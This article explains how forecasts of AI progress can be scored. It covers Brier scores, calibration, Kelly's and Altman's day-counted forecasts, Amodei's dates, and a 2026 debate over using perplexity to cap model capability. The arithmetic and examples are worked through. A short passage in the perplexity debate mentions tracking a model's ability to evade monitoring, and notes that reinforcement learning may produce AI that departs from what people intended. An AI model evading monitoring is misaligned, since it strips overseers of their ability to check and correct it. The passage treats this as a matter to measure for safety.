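# Forecasting AI over 5,000 days, and how such forecasts can be tested

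## What a 5,000-day forecast is and how it can be scored

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are predictions of what machines will be able to do, and by when. They come from researchers, company heads, survey panels, forecasting websites and betting markets. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 count of around 1,300 public predictions of when AI will reach human level. Governments and firms plan around such dates, so it matters whether anyone can tell a good forecast from a bad one, preferably before the date arrives.

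A 5,000-day forecast is judged 5,000 days after it is made, a period called the forecast horizon. The technology writer Kevin Kelly used this length in 2007 when talking about the future of the web. It also falls within the "few thousand days" that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave in 2024 as a possible wait for superintelligence. The exact number is arbitrary, but a technology can change beyond recognition in that time, and the forecaster will probably still be around to be held accountable.

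A 5,000-day forecast covers about 13.7 years. As of early December 2026, only forecasts made before 29 March 2013 have run their full course, and a forecast made on 6 December 2026 will come due on 14 August 2040. In early 2013 neural networks had only just begun to beat older methods at recognising images, so almost all the completed forecasts came from people who had not seen the technology behind today's systems. Forecasts by people who had seen it are still running and can only be partly tested so far.

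### The parts of a testable forecast

A forecast that other people can score specifies an event, a date, a probability, the rules for deciding whether the event has happened (the resolution criteria), and who will apply those rules. Most old forecasts lack at least one of these. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, looked for the track record of forecasts looking ten or more years ahead. His report, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, mainly gives reasons why that record is so hard to establish.

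The most obvious problem in scoring forecasts is vague wording. Anyone can check a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would be 380 parts per million by 2000. It is harder to score a 1964 forecast that a "central data storage facility with wide access" would come into use between 1971 and 1991. The internet is something like this, but "wide access" could mean access for thousands, millions or billions of people, and each reading puts the event in a different decade. Another 1964 forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count.

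Even a precisely worded forecast can't be scored if the data are missing when it comes due. One forecast made in 1980 was that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, but the researchers who later checked it found only two sources, neither with a figure for that exact year. This problem is serious for AI forecasts. The obvious way to measure AI progress is with a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems bunch together near the top score. If a 5,000-day forecast depends on a single benchmark, that benchmark will probably saturate before the forecast comes due.

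Old forecasts seldom include a probability. Without one, we can't tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time was well calibrated, having been 50% sure each time, or badly overconfident, having been 90% sure. Words such as "likely" don't help much, since readers take them to mean very different things.

Clear resolution criteria are hard to write. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a bet from 2016 about whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish of cultured meat for less than $100. By late 2021 it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle the matter. Metaculus, a website that collects probabilities from its users and scores them later, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question, and suggests asking for the country's score in the *Freedom in the World*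 report for 2050. That is easy to settle, but it is a different question, because a country could lose many points without collapsing. AI forecasters also change the question whenever they replace "human-level AI" with something measurable. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* includes a check for whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria, which also matters to readers who see only the headline.

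When no measurable criterion fits a question, a person can judge the outcome. Muehlhauser's example is a Metaculus question on whether either of two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of low-energy nuclear reactions by the end of 2018. Two named people would decide the answer, and if they disagreed, three named physicists would vote. A forecaster then has to predict how the judges will rule as well as what will happen, and allow for the chance that they decline to judge or are no longer available.

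A question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has all five parts. The event is the arrival of a commercially available AI system that meets two criteria. It must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The date is 2100. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. The judge is the institute's panel, more than half of whom must agree that such a system exists. The question is careful but still has two weaknesses. The panel might have to keep meeting for up to seventy-odd years, and a footnote on the same page summarises the definition as AI that beats "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, which is a higher bar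 than the 90th percentile.

### AGI, HLMI and transformative AI

That question is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that matches people across most mental work. AGI has no standard definition. In its founding charter, OpenAI describes it as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it is "most".

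The main surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Zhang and colleagues used HLMI to mean "human-level machine intelligence" and asked about an easier target, machines that collectively outdo the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The remaining tasks could matter a great deal, since they are presumably the hardest for machines to do.

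Transformative AI is defined by its consequences. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy introduced the term in 2016 for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters sometimes quantify this, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The consequences may come long after the capability. Sarma and colleagues recount that factories adopted electricity two to four decades before it raised productivity across American manufacturing. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

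Forecast dates can shift by decades depending on how human-level performance is defined. In the autumn of 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. One group gave dates for HLMI and another for the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

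The 69-year gap is hard to defend. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. The full-automation group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have led them to give later dates, and some may have been thinking of adoption despite the instruction. The gap changes what the survey implies for a 5,000-day window, which would close in mid-2037 if it opened with the survey. The researchers gave full automation about a 10% chance by then. They gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a chance between 10% and 50% by mid-2037. Answers also shift depending on whether the question asks for a year or a probability.

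### The Brier score and calibration

Once the outcomes are in, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Write each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Take the gap between the probability and the outcome, square it, and average over all N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. Here is an invented forecaster with four questions:

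| Probability given | What happened | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | event occurred | 0.01 |
| 70% | event occurred | 0.09 |
| 40% | event did not occur | 0.16 |
| 20% | event occurred | 0.64 |
| Average | | 0.225 |

The forecaster was on the right side of 50% in three of the four forecasts, but the one bad miss accounts for most of the total. Levermore (2023), who scored an older set of AI predictions, notes that a perfect and fully confident forecaster scores 0, one who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33. The forecaster's 0.225 is therefore only a little better than always saying 50%.

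Squaring the gap also gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Someone who believes that an event has probability p, and reports q, can expect a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is smallest when q equals p, so forecasters can't expect to improve their score by reporting a higher or lower probability than they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

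Calibration measures only how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. Calibration is desirable, but it is easy to achieve on its own. Muehlhauser points out that anyone can be perfectly calibrated by predicting, with 50% confidence, that a fair coin will come up heads. Suppose five of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave every event 50% is calibrated and scores 0.25. Another gave 80% to five of the events, of which four happened, and 20% to the other five, of which one happened. This forecaster is also calibrated, but gets a better score, 0.16, for distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

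### Why one big event tests little

Both measures need many outcomes, and AGI can arrive only once. American presidential elections pose a milder form of the problem. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) compares a forecaster who calls 75% of elections correctly with a pundit who tosses a coin. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead, a 12.5% chance of being behind, and a 50% chance of being tied. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of holding the better record. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time needs 559 elections. These figures rest on generous assumptions, including that skill never changes and that elections are independent of one another.

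A forecast whose window is still open provides even less to score, because the event not having happened yet is weak evidence. Suppose a bold forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening within 5,000 days, a cautious one gives it 10%, and each thinks the chance is the same every day. The daily chance is then about 1 in 7,200 for the bold forecaster and 1 in 47,500 for the cautious one. If P is a forecaster's probability for the whole window, the chance of reaching day t without the event is (1 − P)^(t/5,000). The ratio of the two forecasters' chances of reaching day t without the event is the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the evidence favours one forecaster over the other.

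| What has happened | Chance according to the bold forecaster | Chance according to the cautious forecaster | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event after 1,000 days | 87.1% | 97.9% | the cautious one, 1.12 to 1 |
| No event after 5,000 days | 50% | 90% | the cautious one, 1.8 to 1 |
| Event within 5,000 days | 50% | 10% | the bold one, 5 to 1 |

An observer who starts out trusting the two forecasters equally should, after 1,000 days (2.7 years) without the event, give the cautious forecaster a 53% chance of having the better model of the world. After the full 5,000 days without it, that chance rises to 64%, which is only weak evidence after nearly fourteen years. If the event does happen, the observer should give the bold forecaster an 83% chance, which is useful evidence but far from proof.

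A Brier score from a single question can mislead, because it mostly reflects how confident the forecaster was and how the event happened to turn out. For example, a cautious forecaster might give an event a 10% chance of happening within 5,000 days, and a bold one 50%. If it doesn't happen, the cautious forecaster scores 0.01 and the bold one 0.25, where lower is better. That gap looks large, but the outcome favors the cautious forecaster by only 1.8 to 1.

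The assumption of a constant daily chance also matters. Suppose the bold forecaster had put the whole 50% into the last 1,000 days of the window. Then that forecaster would have expected 4,000 days without the event, and seeing them would slightly favour the *bold* forecast, by about 1.09 to 1. Someone who knows only the total probability for the window cannot tell whether the forecaster assumed a constant daily chance or put the probability at the end. This is a good reason to ask for an AI timeline, a forecast that ideally gives a probability for each year. Zhang and colleagues add that, under a single cut-off date, an event that arrives a week late counts as a miss, although most people would call the forecast close. Giving a probability for every date avoids this problem.

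### Testing before the window closes

For a forecast that is still running, there are five things to do other than wait.

1. Score the milestones. These are narrower, earlier achievements, such as writing a hit song or winning a particular game, whose dates come up before the main forecast is due.
2. Check the model's inputs. If a forecast comes out of a calculation, one can compare the assumed price of computing power, or the assumed spending on AI, with what people later measured.
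3. Compare the forecast with a simple baseline. The usual ones are that nothing changes and that the recent trend continues; a forecaster who cannot beat these has added nothing to them.
4. Check that the answers are consistent. The probability of AGI by 2035 cannot be higher than the probability of AGI by 2040.
5. Ask people to predict a later panel's judgement. This gives them something to be right or wrong about long before the event itself.

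Milestones are the most direct of these tests, but they have two weaknesses. First, Levermore warns that accuracy on near-term questions may reveal little about accuracy on distant ones, and Sarma and colleagues make the same point about calibration. Second, milestone results are correlated. If AI in general moves faster than a forecaster expected, many milestones will come early together. Grimmer and colleagues give a formula for the same problem among states in an election. Applied to a single forecast window with N milestones, it gives the variance of the measured accuracy as σ²(1 − ρ)/N + σ²ρ, where σ² is the variance of one result and ρ is the correlation between any two. Adding milestones shrinks only the first term. If ρ were 0.3, thirty milestones would provide about as much information as three independent ones.

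Inputs are easier to measure than capabilities, and Sarma and colleagues count trends in computing power among the more robust signals in the field. But computing power is necessary but not sufficient for AGI, so a modeller could get every input right and still be wrong about the resulting capabilities. A modeller could also get two inputs wrong and still forecast capabilities correctly because the errors cancel out. Comparing forecasts with baselines helps avoid giving people credit for easy ones, such as Muehlhauser's example that world population will exceed five billion in ten years' time.

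One can check forecasts for consistency as soon as they are made. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten such checks on AI systems that make forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of the two main American parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, for example, a trader could bet against both and be sure of a profit, and the size of that profit measures the inconsistency. They then compared the results with the same forecasters' Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, but other checks gave little signal.

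Those forecasters were language models, and the questions resolved within months, so the result may not carry over to people forecasting AGI. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that corrected its own inconsistencies. It did better on the checks they had corrected for, but no better at forecasting. Consistency checks therefore seem more useful for catching bad forecasts than for certifying good ones. They are right to flag the dates of 2047 and 2116 as inconsistent, at least for anyone who accepts that jobs are made of tasks.

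Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested a version of the panel idea in which forecasters earn rewards for predicting the median answer of another, skilled group. In their experiment these forecasters were about as accurate as others whose rewards depended on real outcomes. The skilled group were "superforecasters", people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that predicting superforecasters gave participants more reason to be truthful than predicting their equals would have. The main danger is shared bias, since a forecaster who expects the other group to be too optimistic does best by being too optimistic as well. Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong track records have been well calibrated on subjects such as elections and pandemics, but nobody yet has a track record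 of forecasting AI 5,000 days ahead.

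## Two forecasts counted in days: Kevin Kelly in 2007 and Sam Altman in 2024

Kevin Kelly and Sam Altman both gave their forecasts in days, which sounds precise. The period Kelly forecast ended in 2021, so anyone can compare his forecast with what happened. Altman's may not end for more than a decade, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence against his forecast.

### Kelly's next 5,000 days

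In *The next 5,000 days of the web*, a talk to the EG conference that December, Kelly (2007) noted that the web was only about 5,000 days old and asked what the next 5,000 would bring. Those 5,000 days ended in August or early September 2021, depending on the day of the talk.

Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thought that the world's computers and phones were turning into a single machine. He predicted that over the next 5,000 days people would give this machine a "body" by putting a small piece of the web into every object they made. They would also reorganise it to link data to data instead of page to page, and become dependent on it. The transcript on the website Wild Culture contains about nine claims about what would happen by 2021. Kelly attached no probabilities to them, so they have no Brier score, but one can still judge each against the world of 2021.

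| Kelly's claim | Verdict | The world in August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Every screen opens onto one machine, and computing moves to remote servers | Partly met | People kept mail, photos and films on remote servers, but rival companies ran these as separate systems |
| Documents and spreadsheets move to the web | Met | Schools and offices routinely used Google Docs and Microsoft's online Office |
| Phones go through the web | Met | Smartphones were the main way of getting online in much of the world |
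| Every manufactured item contains a connection | Unmet | Billions of watches, speakers, cars and doorbells did; nearly all shoes and chairs did not |
| Television, film and video merge into one medium | Partly met | Streaming services carried all three, but cinemas and broadcasters were still in business |
| Data link to data, every person has a unique ID, and one list of friends works on every site | Partly met | Google's Knowledge Graph had linked facts about people and places since 2012, but there was no universal ID and social networks kept their friend lists to themselves |
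| The web anticipates what people want | Met | Search boxes completed queries, and video sites and news feeds chose items for each user |
| Total personalisation requires total transparency | Too vague | Companies collected a great deal of personal data, but nobody can say when either becomes total |
| People become "completely codependent" on the machine | Too vague | Lockdowns had moved work and school online in many countries, while over a third of the world's people were still offline |

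That makes three claims met, three partly met, one unmet and two too vague to judge. A more lenient judge, who read Kelly's "every" as "many" and "completely" as "heavily", would count five as met.

Kelly also seems to have contradicted the claim about objects. After saying that every artefact would soon contain a sliver of the web, Kelly told the same audience that linking directly to a physical thing, such as a particular seat on a plane, would not come within 5,000 days. A scorer who used only the later remark would count the absence of such links as a success.

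The three clear successes also look less impressive when compared with simply assuming that current trends would continue. Google Docs already existed, and Kelly mentioned it. Phones were, in Kelly's words, "beginning to" go through the web, and online shops had been recommending products for years. Kelly did worse on the claims that went beyond existing trends, such as the single machine, the universal ID and the connected shoe.

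Kelly said the machine would have a kind of intelligence, though not a conscious one. He did not predict that companies would develop AI by training neural networks on enormous collections of text and images. By the end of the 5,000 days, OpenAI's GPT-3 had been writing passable essays for over a year. Kelly also missed the app stores that put much of what people do on phones outside the web, and he said little about misinformation or online crime.

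Kelly's earlier essay, *We Are the Web* (2005), came closer on AI. He argued that people who tagged photographs on Flickr were teaching the machine to name images, and that the links between captions and pictures formed a neural net that could learn. Developers later trained image models on captioned pictures from the web in much this way. Kelly also predicted that desktop operating systems would be "largely irrelevant" by 2015 and that the web would be the only operating system worth writing software for. But in 2015 programmers were writing separate apps for Apple's and Google's phones.

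### Six billion brains by 2040

Kelly also made a longer-range forecast in the talk. He estimated that the machine of 2007 was about as powerful as one human brain, noted that brains don't double in power every two years, and concluded that the machine would equal six billion brains in 30 years. By 2040, he said, its processing would exceed that of all humanity. He connected this forecast with the charts of the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

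The arithmetic is wrong. Thirty years allows 15 two-year doublings, so the machine would equal 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, brains. Extending the period to 2040 gives about 93,000. Reaching six billion would take about 32.5 doublings, or 65 years at Kelly's rate, until about 2072. To reach it in 30 years, the machine would have to double every 11 months. Perhaps Kelly had a faster rate in mind, since the number of chips was growing as well as their speed, but the talk gives no other figure.

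The forecast's starting point is also unclear. Kelly said that a quadrillion transistors was almost the same as the number of neurons in a brain, and that the machine had 170 quadrillion. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so the machine had about two million transistors for each one. Between the 2005 essay and the 2007 talk, Kelly's figure for the machine's working memory rose 45,000-fold, from 200 terabytes to nine exabytes, while the figure for its transistors fell from a quintillion to 170 quadrillion. Kelly must have changed the method of counting. Anyone testing the forecast in 2040 would first have to decide what to count.

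Kelly has since made another 5,000-day forecast. In *The Next 5,000 Days*, a short 2021 book published only in Japanese and Korean, he told the journalist Kazumoto Ohno to expect the dawn of the "Mirrorworld" (a world of virtual and augmented reality) and many varieties of AI, most of which people won't see. The 5,000 days end between September 2034 and September 2035. AI has a much larger part than it had in the 2007 forecast, but the new forecast will be at least as hard to score, because even slight progress could count as a "dawn" and the forecast could be right even if people don't see the AIs.

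### Altman's few thousand days

On 23 September 2024, Sam Altman wrote in *The Intelligence Age*, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)". He added that "it may take longer", but was confident that we would reach superintelligence.

Counting from that day, 2,000 days end on 16 March 2030, 3,000 on 10 December 2032 and 5,000 on 2 June 2038. About 800 days had passed by early December 2026. Journalists interpreted "a few thousand days" differently. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, took it as 2,000 to 5,000 days, or five and a half to nearly fourteen years. VentureBeat, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon*, took it as 1,000 days, or 2.7 years, and contrasted that with the five years it said most experts gave.

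Agreeing on a date would not make the forecast testable. If superintelligence arrives by then, it was possible. If it doesn't arrive, it may still have been possible, and Altman did say that it might take longer. The confident part, that people will get there, has no deadline at all. To score the forecast, a reader has to supply the probability, and that choice decides the result:

| Probability a reader takes "possible" to mean | Brier score if superintelligence arrives in time | Brier score if it does not |
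|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Superintelligence needs defining too. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI's earlier description of it as AI "vastly smarter than humans", which doesn't specify which tasks count or how much better than humans the AI must be at them.

Altman didn't present the sentence as a formal forecast, and not every blog post needs resolution criteria. But many people treated it as a forecast, and they could infer from it that he didn't think superintelligence was a century away.

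### What OpenAI said next

Altman sounded more confident about superintelligence in 2025, describing humanity as "close to building digital superintelligence" in an essay quoted by TechRadar. But he also called AGI "not a super-useful term" that year, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI had stopped treating AGI as a single sudden event. That view may well be more realistic, but it makes the arrival of AGI harder to date.

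OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) gives the example of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. OpenAI wrote that the popular version of this milestone had gone "whooshing by" and that daily life had carried on much as before.

The same post, from November 2025, contains a forecast that people can already score. OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In November 2026 Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, with a mathematician guiding the early stages. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes the disarray this caused among mathematicians. The proof was a significant discovery, and it came more than a year earlier than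 OpenAI had forecast.

Altman's tone softened for a while in the spring of 2026, when he wrote in *Our principles* (2026) of what AI "could" make real and warned that good outcomes were not guaranteed. TechRadar took this as a sign that AGI had not yet arrived. His tone was a poor guide to progress, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might eventually see the model as the start of AGI, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Altman told Axios (2026) that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", and told customers that a model that invented important things would be "very AGI-like". Both men's wording still allows for AGI to arrive later.

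OpenAI's more useful statements about timing now concern AI research itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that in June 2026 the company expected AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress "within the next few years". By September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought it would not be long before AI systems could improve themselves without human intervention, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki also thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. This forecast is still weak because it says only that the burst "could" come, but people will soon be able to look for the breakthroughs.

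### Amodei's dates

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a forecast in October 2024 that is much easier to test. He described "powerful AI", a term he used instead of AGI. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and write very good novels. It could use a computer as a remote worker does, and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself. Its owners could run millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Anthropic hedged much less in March 2025, when it told the American government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

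This forecast has an event and a date but no probability or judge. As of early December 2026, Claude has convincingly met the part about unsolved theorems. The rest of the description covers most fields, and a proof in number theory doesn't show whether a system is better than the best biologists or novelists. Landymore reports that Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI could be close to building more powerful versions of itself without human involvement. That is consistent with the forecast being close to coming true, but not fully there. The deadline in Anthropic's version is only a few months away.

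If powerful AI arrives in 2028, Amodei's forecast will have been wrong by a year. It would still have been more useful in 2024 than Altman's, because people could plan around it and later check whether it was right.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Altman's 2024 sentence left superintelligence undefined, but on 30 November 2026 he and Brockman proposed a way to measure it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They suggested perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", as a shared measure, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

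Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Testers then give it text it has not seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Researchers also call this the pretraining loss, and lower is better. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% to 45%.

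Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from getting better at this kind of prediction. If so, even a seemingly small gain over four years could matter. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found some evidence for this view. Models of different sizes that had the same loss did equally well on other tasks, and some abilities appeared only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. However, their models shared the same training text, tokens and design, unlike models from rival companies.

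Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit. The first is that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as coding and receives rewards for success. His figures, reported in Chinese by 凤凰网科技 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), show this for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

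Kaplan's other objections are that companies could respond by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model was just as good, or by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. Kaplan would also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

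Most of this debate is about safety limits, but a forecaster needs a number that can settle a question years later. An advantage of perplexity is that it doesn't have the ceiling that makes ordinary benchmarks useless within a couple of years, and Lorica notes that it has remained useful while many of them have become obsolete. "OpenAI will train a model with a log-perplexity below 0.70 on its current test by the end of 2027" would be a good forecast.

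It would also distinguish between two views of the trend. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the testing organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. From 0.8, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about eight months at the new rate and in four and a half years at the old one. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki admits to not knowing what they will be.

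That admission is the main reason perplexity can't be the resolution criterion for superintelligence. Nobody knows which score corresponds to which ability. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted where on OpenAI's chart each capability would fall, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Human performance isn't a useful threshold either, because language models became better than people at guessing the next token years ago, when they were still bad at most other things.

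Perplexity can be a misleading basis for forecasting capabilities. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a forecast based on perplexity alone would have shown a plateau. Yet progress in capabilities sped up over much of that period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, had been growing almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

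Comparing companies is harder still, because their models divide text into tokens differently. If one model treats "forecast" as a single token and gives it a probability of 25%, its loss is 1.39. If another splits the word into "fore" and "cast" and gives each 50%, it also gives the whole word 25%, but its average loss per token is only 0.69. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the companies would still need a shared test. OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase, which outsiders can't inspect, and Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify who would check the results.

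Perplexity is better suited to testing a forecast's inputs within one company, where it could show whether pretraining was advancing as fast as the forecaster had assumed. Other tests would be needed to measure what the finished models could do.

### Company leaders as forecasters

Unlike other forecasters, Altman and Amodei see models months before release, know how much their companies plan to spend, and can watch training results as they come in. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster around February 2026, but outsiders learned of this only in late November. Kaplan says loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so OpenAI's leaders had this signal about nine months before outsiders did.

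They also have a great deal to gain from being believed. TechSpot pointed out that Altman made his "few thousand days" forecast while OpenAI was trying to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion. A forecast of superintelligence within a few years makes such an investment more attractive, and a forecast that nobody can refute carries little risk for the person making it. They have a political interest as well. When OpenAI published its policy ideas for superintelligence in April 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He found the ideas better than the company's earlier efforts but also pointed to its executives' role in lobbying for industry-friendly policies.

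Company forecasts have a mixed record, whereas commercial interest alone would usually make them too early. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September this was roughly true of some teams at Anthropic and clearly false of the software industry. OpenAI's forecast of very small discoveries in 2026 was too cautious. Two forecasts are far too few to measure a bias, but the second is a good reason not to dismiss everything company leaders say as salesmanship.

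Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would help its competitors. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and Amodei delayed the pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. These actions suggest that the leaders believe their own warnings. The leaders still have a conflict of interest, because a shared limit would also restrain their rivals, and a carelessly designed limit based on loss per token would restrain Anthropic sooner than OpenAI. Kaplan therefore had a commercial reason to object, but the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is still a good argument.

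Company leaders can also change the outcome they are forecasting. Altman told Axios in September 2026 that progress would from then on depend on "how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". If the companies agree to limits and superintelligence has not arrived by 10 December 2032, a scorer could not tell from the date alone whether Altman had overestimated the technology or had helped to hold it back. A better forecast would give one probability with such limits and another without them.

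## Lists of dated predictions: Kahn and Wiener, Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks

A single forecast can be right by luck, but a long list of dated predictions gives a scorer more evidence. Three such lists are now old enough to score at least in part. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener looked 33 years ahead in 1967. Ray Kurzweil looked ten and twenty years ahead in 1999, so his two horizons fall on either side of 5,000 days. Rodney Brooks made predictions in January 2018 with dates running to the middle of the century.

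### The year 2000, seen from 1967

Kahn was a nuclear strategist who co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, and turned to forecasting in the 1960s. *The Year 2000*, which he wrote with Wiener, lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) uses ratings of each forecast that Richard Albright collected from eight experts. The ratings ran from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 met that standard.

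Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, which could mean either that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive or that they thought most had a good chance of arriving. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book has a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener gave these even odds, "give or take a factor of five", which is a probability between about 17% and 83%. They must therefore have given the innovations on the main list a probability above 83%.

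A forecaster who gave each of the 100 innovations a probability of 92.5% and saw 45 come true would have a Brier score of 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 from giving each one 50%. At 83% the score would be 0.39, and even at 65%, a generous reading of "very likely", it would be 0.29. Albright's panel rated only the main list, so there is no hit rate for the 25 less likely innovations, and we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener could separate likely innovations from unlikely ones.

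Computing and communications were their best subjects. The four top-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers. The bottom four were two about human hibernation, one about using nuclear explosives for mining, and one about cheap defences against ballistic missiles. All of the top four extended technologies that already worked in 1967. The computer forecast was also undemanding, since it covered only how widely businesses would use computers and not what computers would be able to do.

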